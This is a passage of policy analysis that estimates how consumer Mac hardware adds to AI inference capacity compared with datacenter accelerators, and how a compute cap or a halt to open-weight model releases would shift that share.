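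Faster memory will help Macs, but so far the world's stock of accelerators has grown more quickly. By the estimates used here, the M5 Ultra has about 2 to 2.5 times the output on R1 of the M3 Ultra, which came out a year and a half earlier, while the stock of accelerators tripled in 2025. A cap would stop that growth, so each new generation of Macs would raise the consumer share. Even if the cap were safe in its first year, a regulator would have to reassess it every few years, especially if the cap counted total arithmetic speed and so kept companies from replacing old accelerators with faster ones.

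If developers stopped releasing new open-weight models, the token counts would stay the same but the tokens would be less valuable. Models already downloaded would keep working for private users and small groups. But if closed models continued to improve, the old open ones would become worse substitutes, and fewer firms would buy Macs to avoid paying for scarce accelerators. New Macs bought by firms account for about three-quarters of the central estimate, so ending the releases would probably lower it more than any restriction on Macs already in people's homes.
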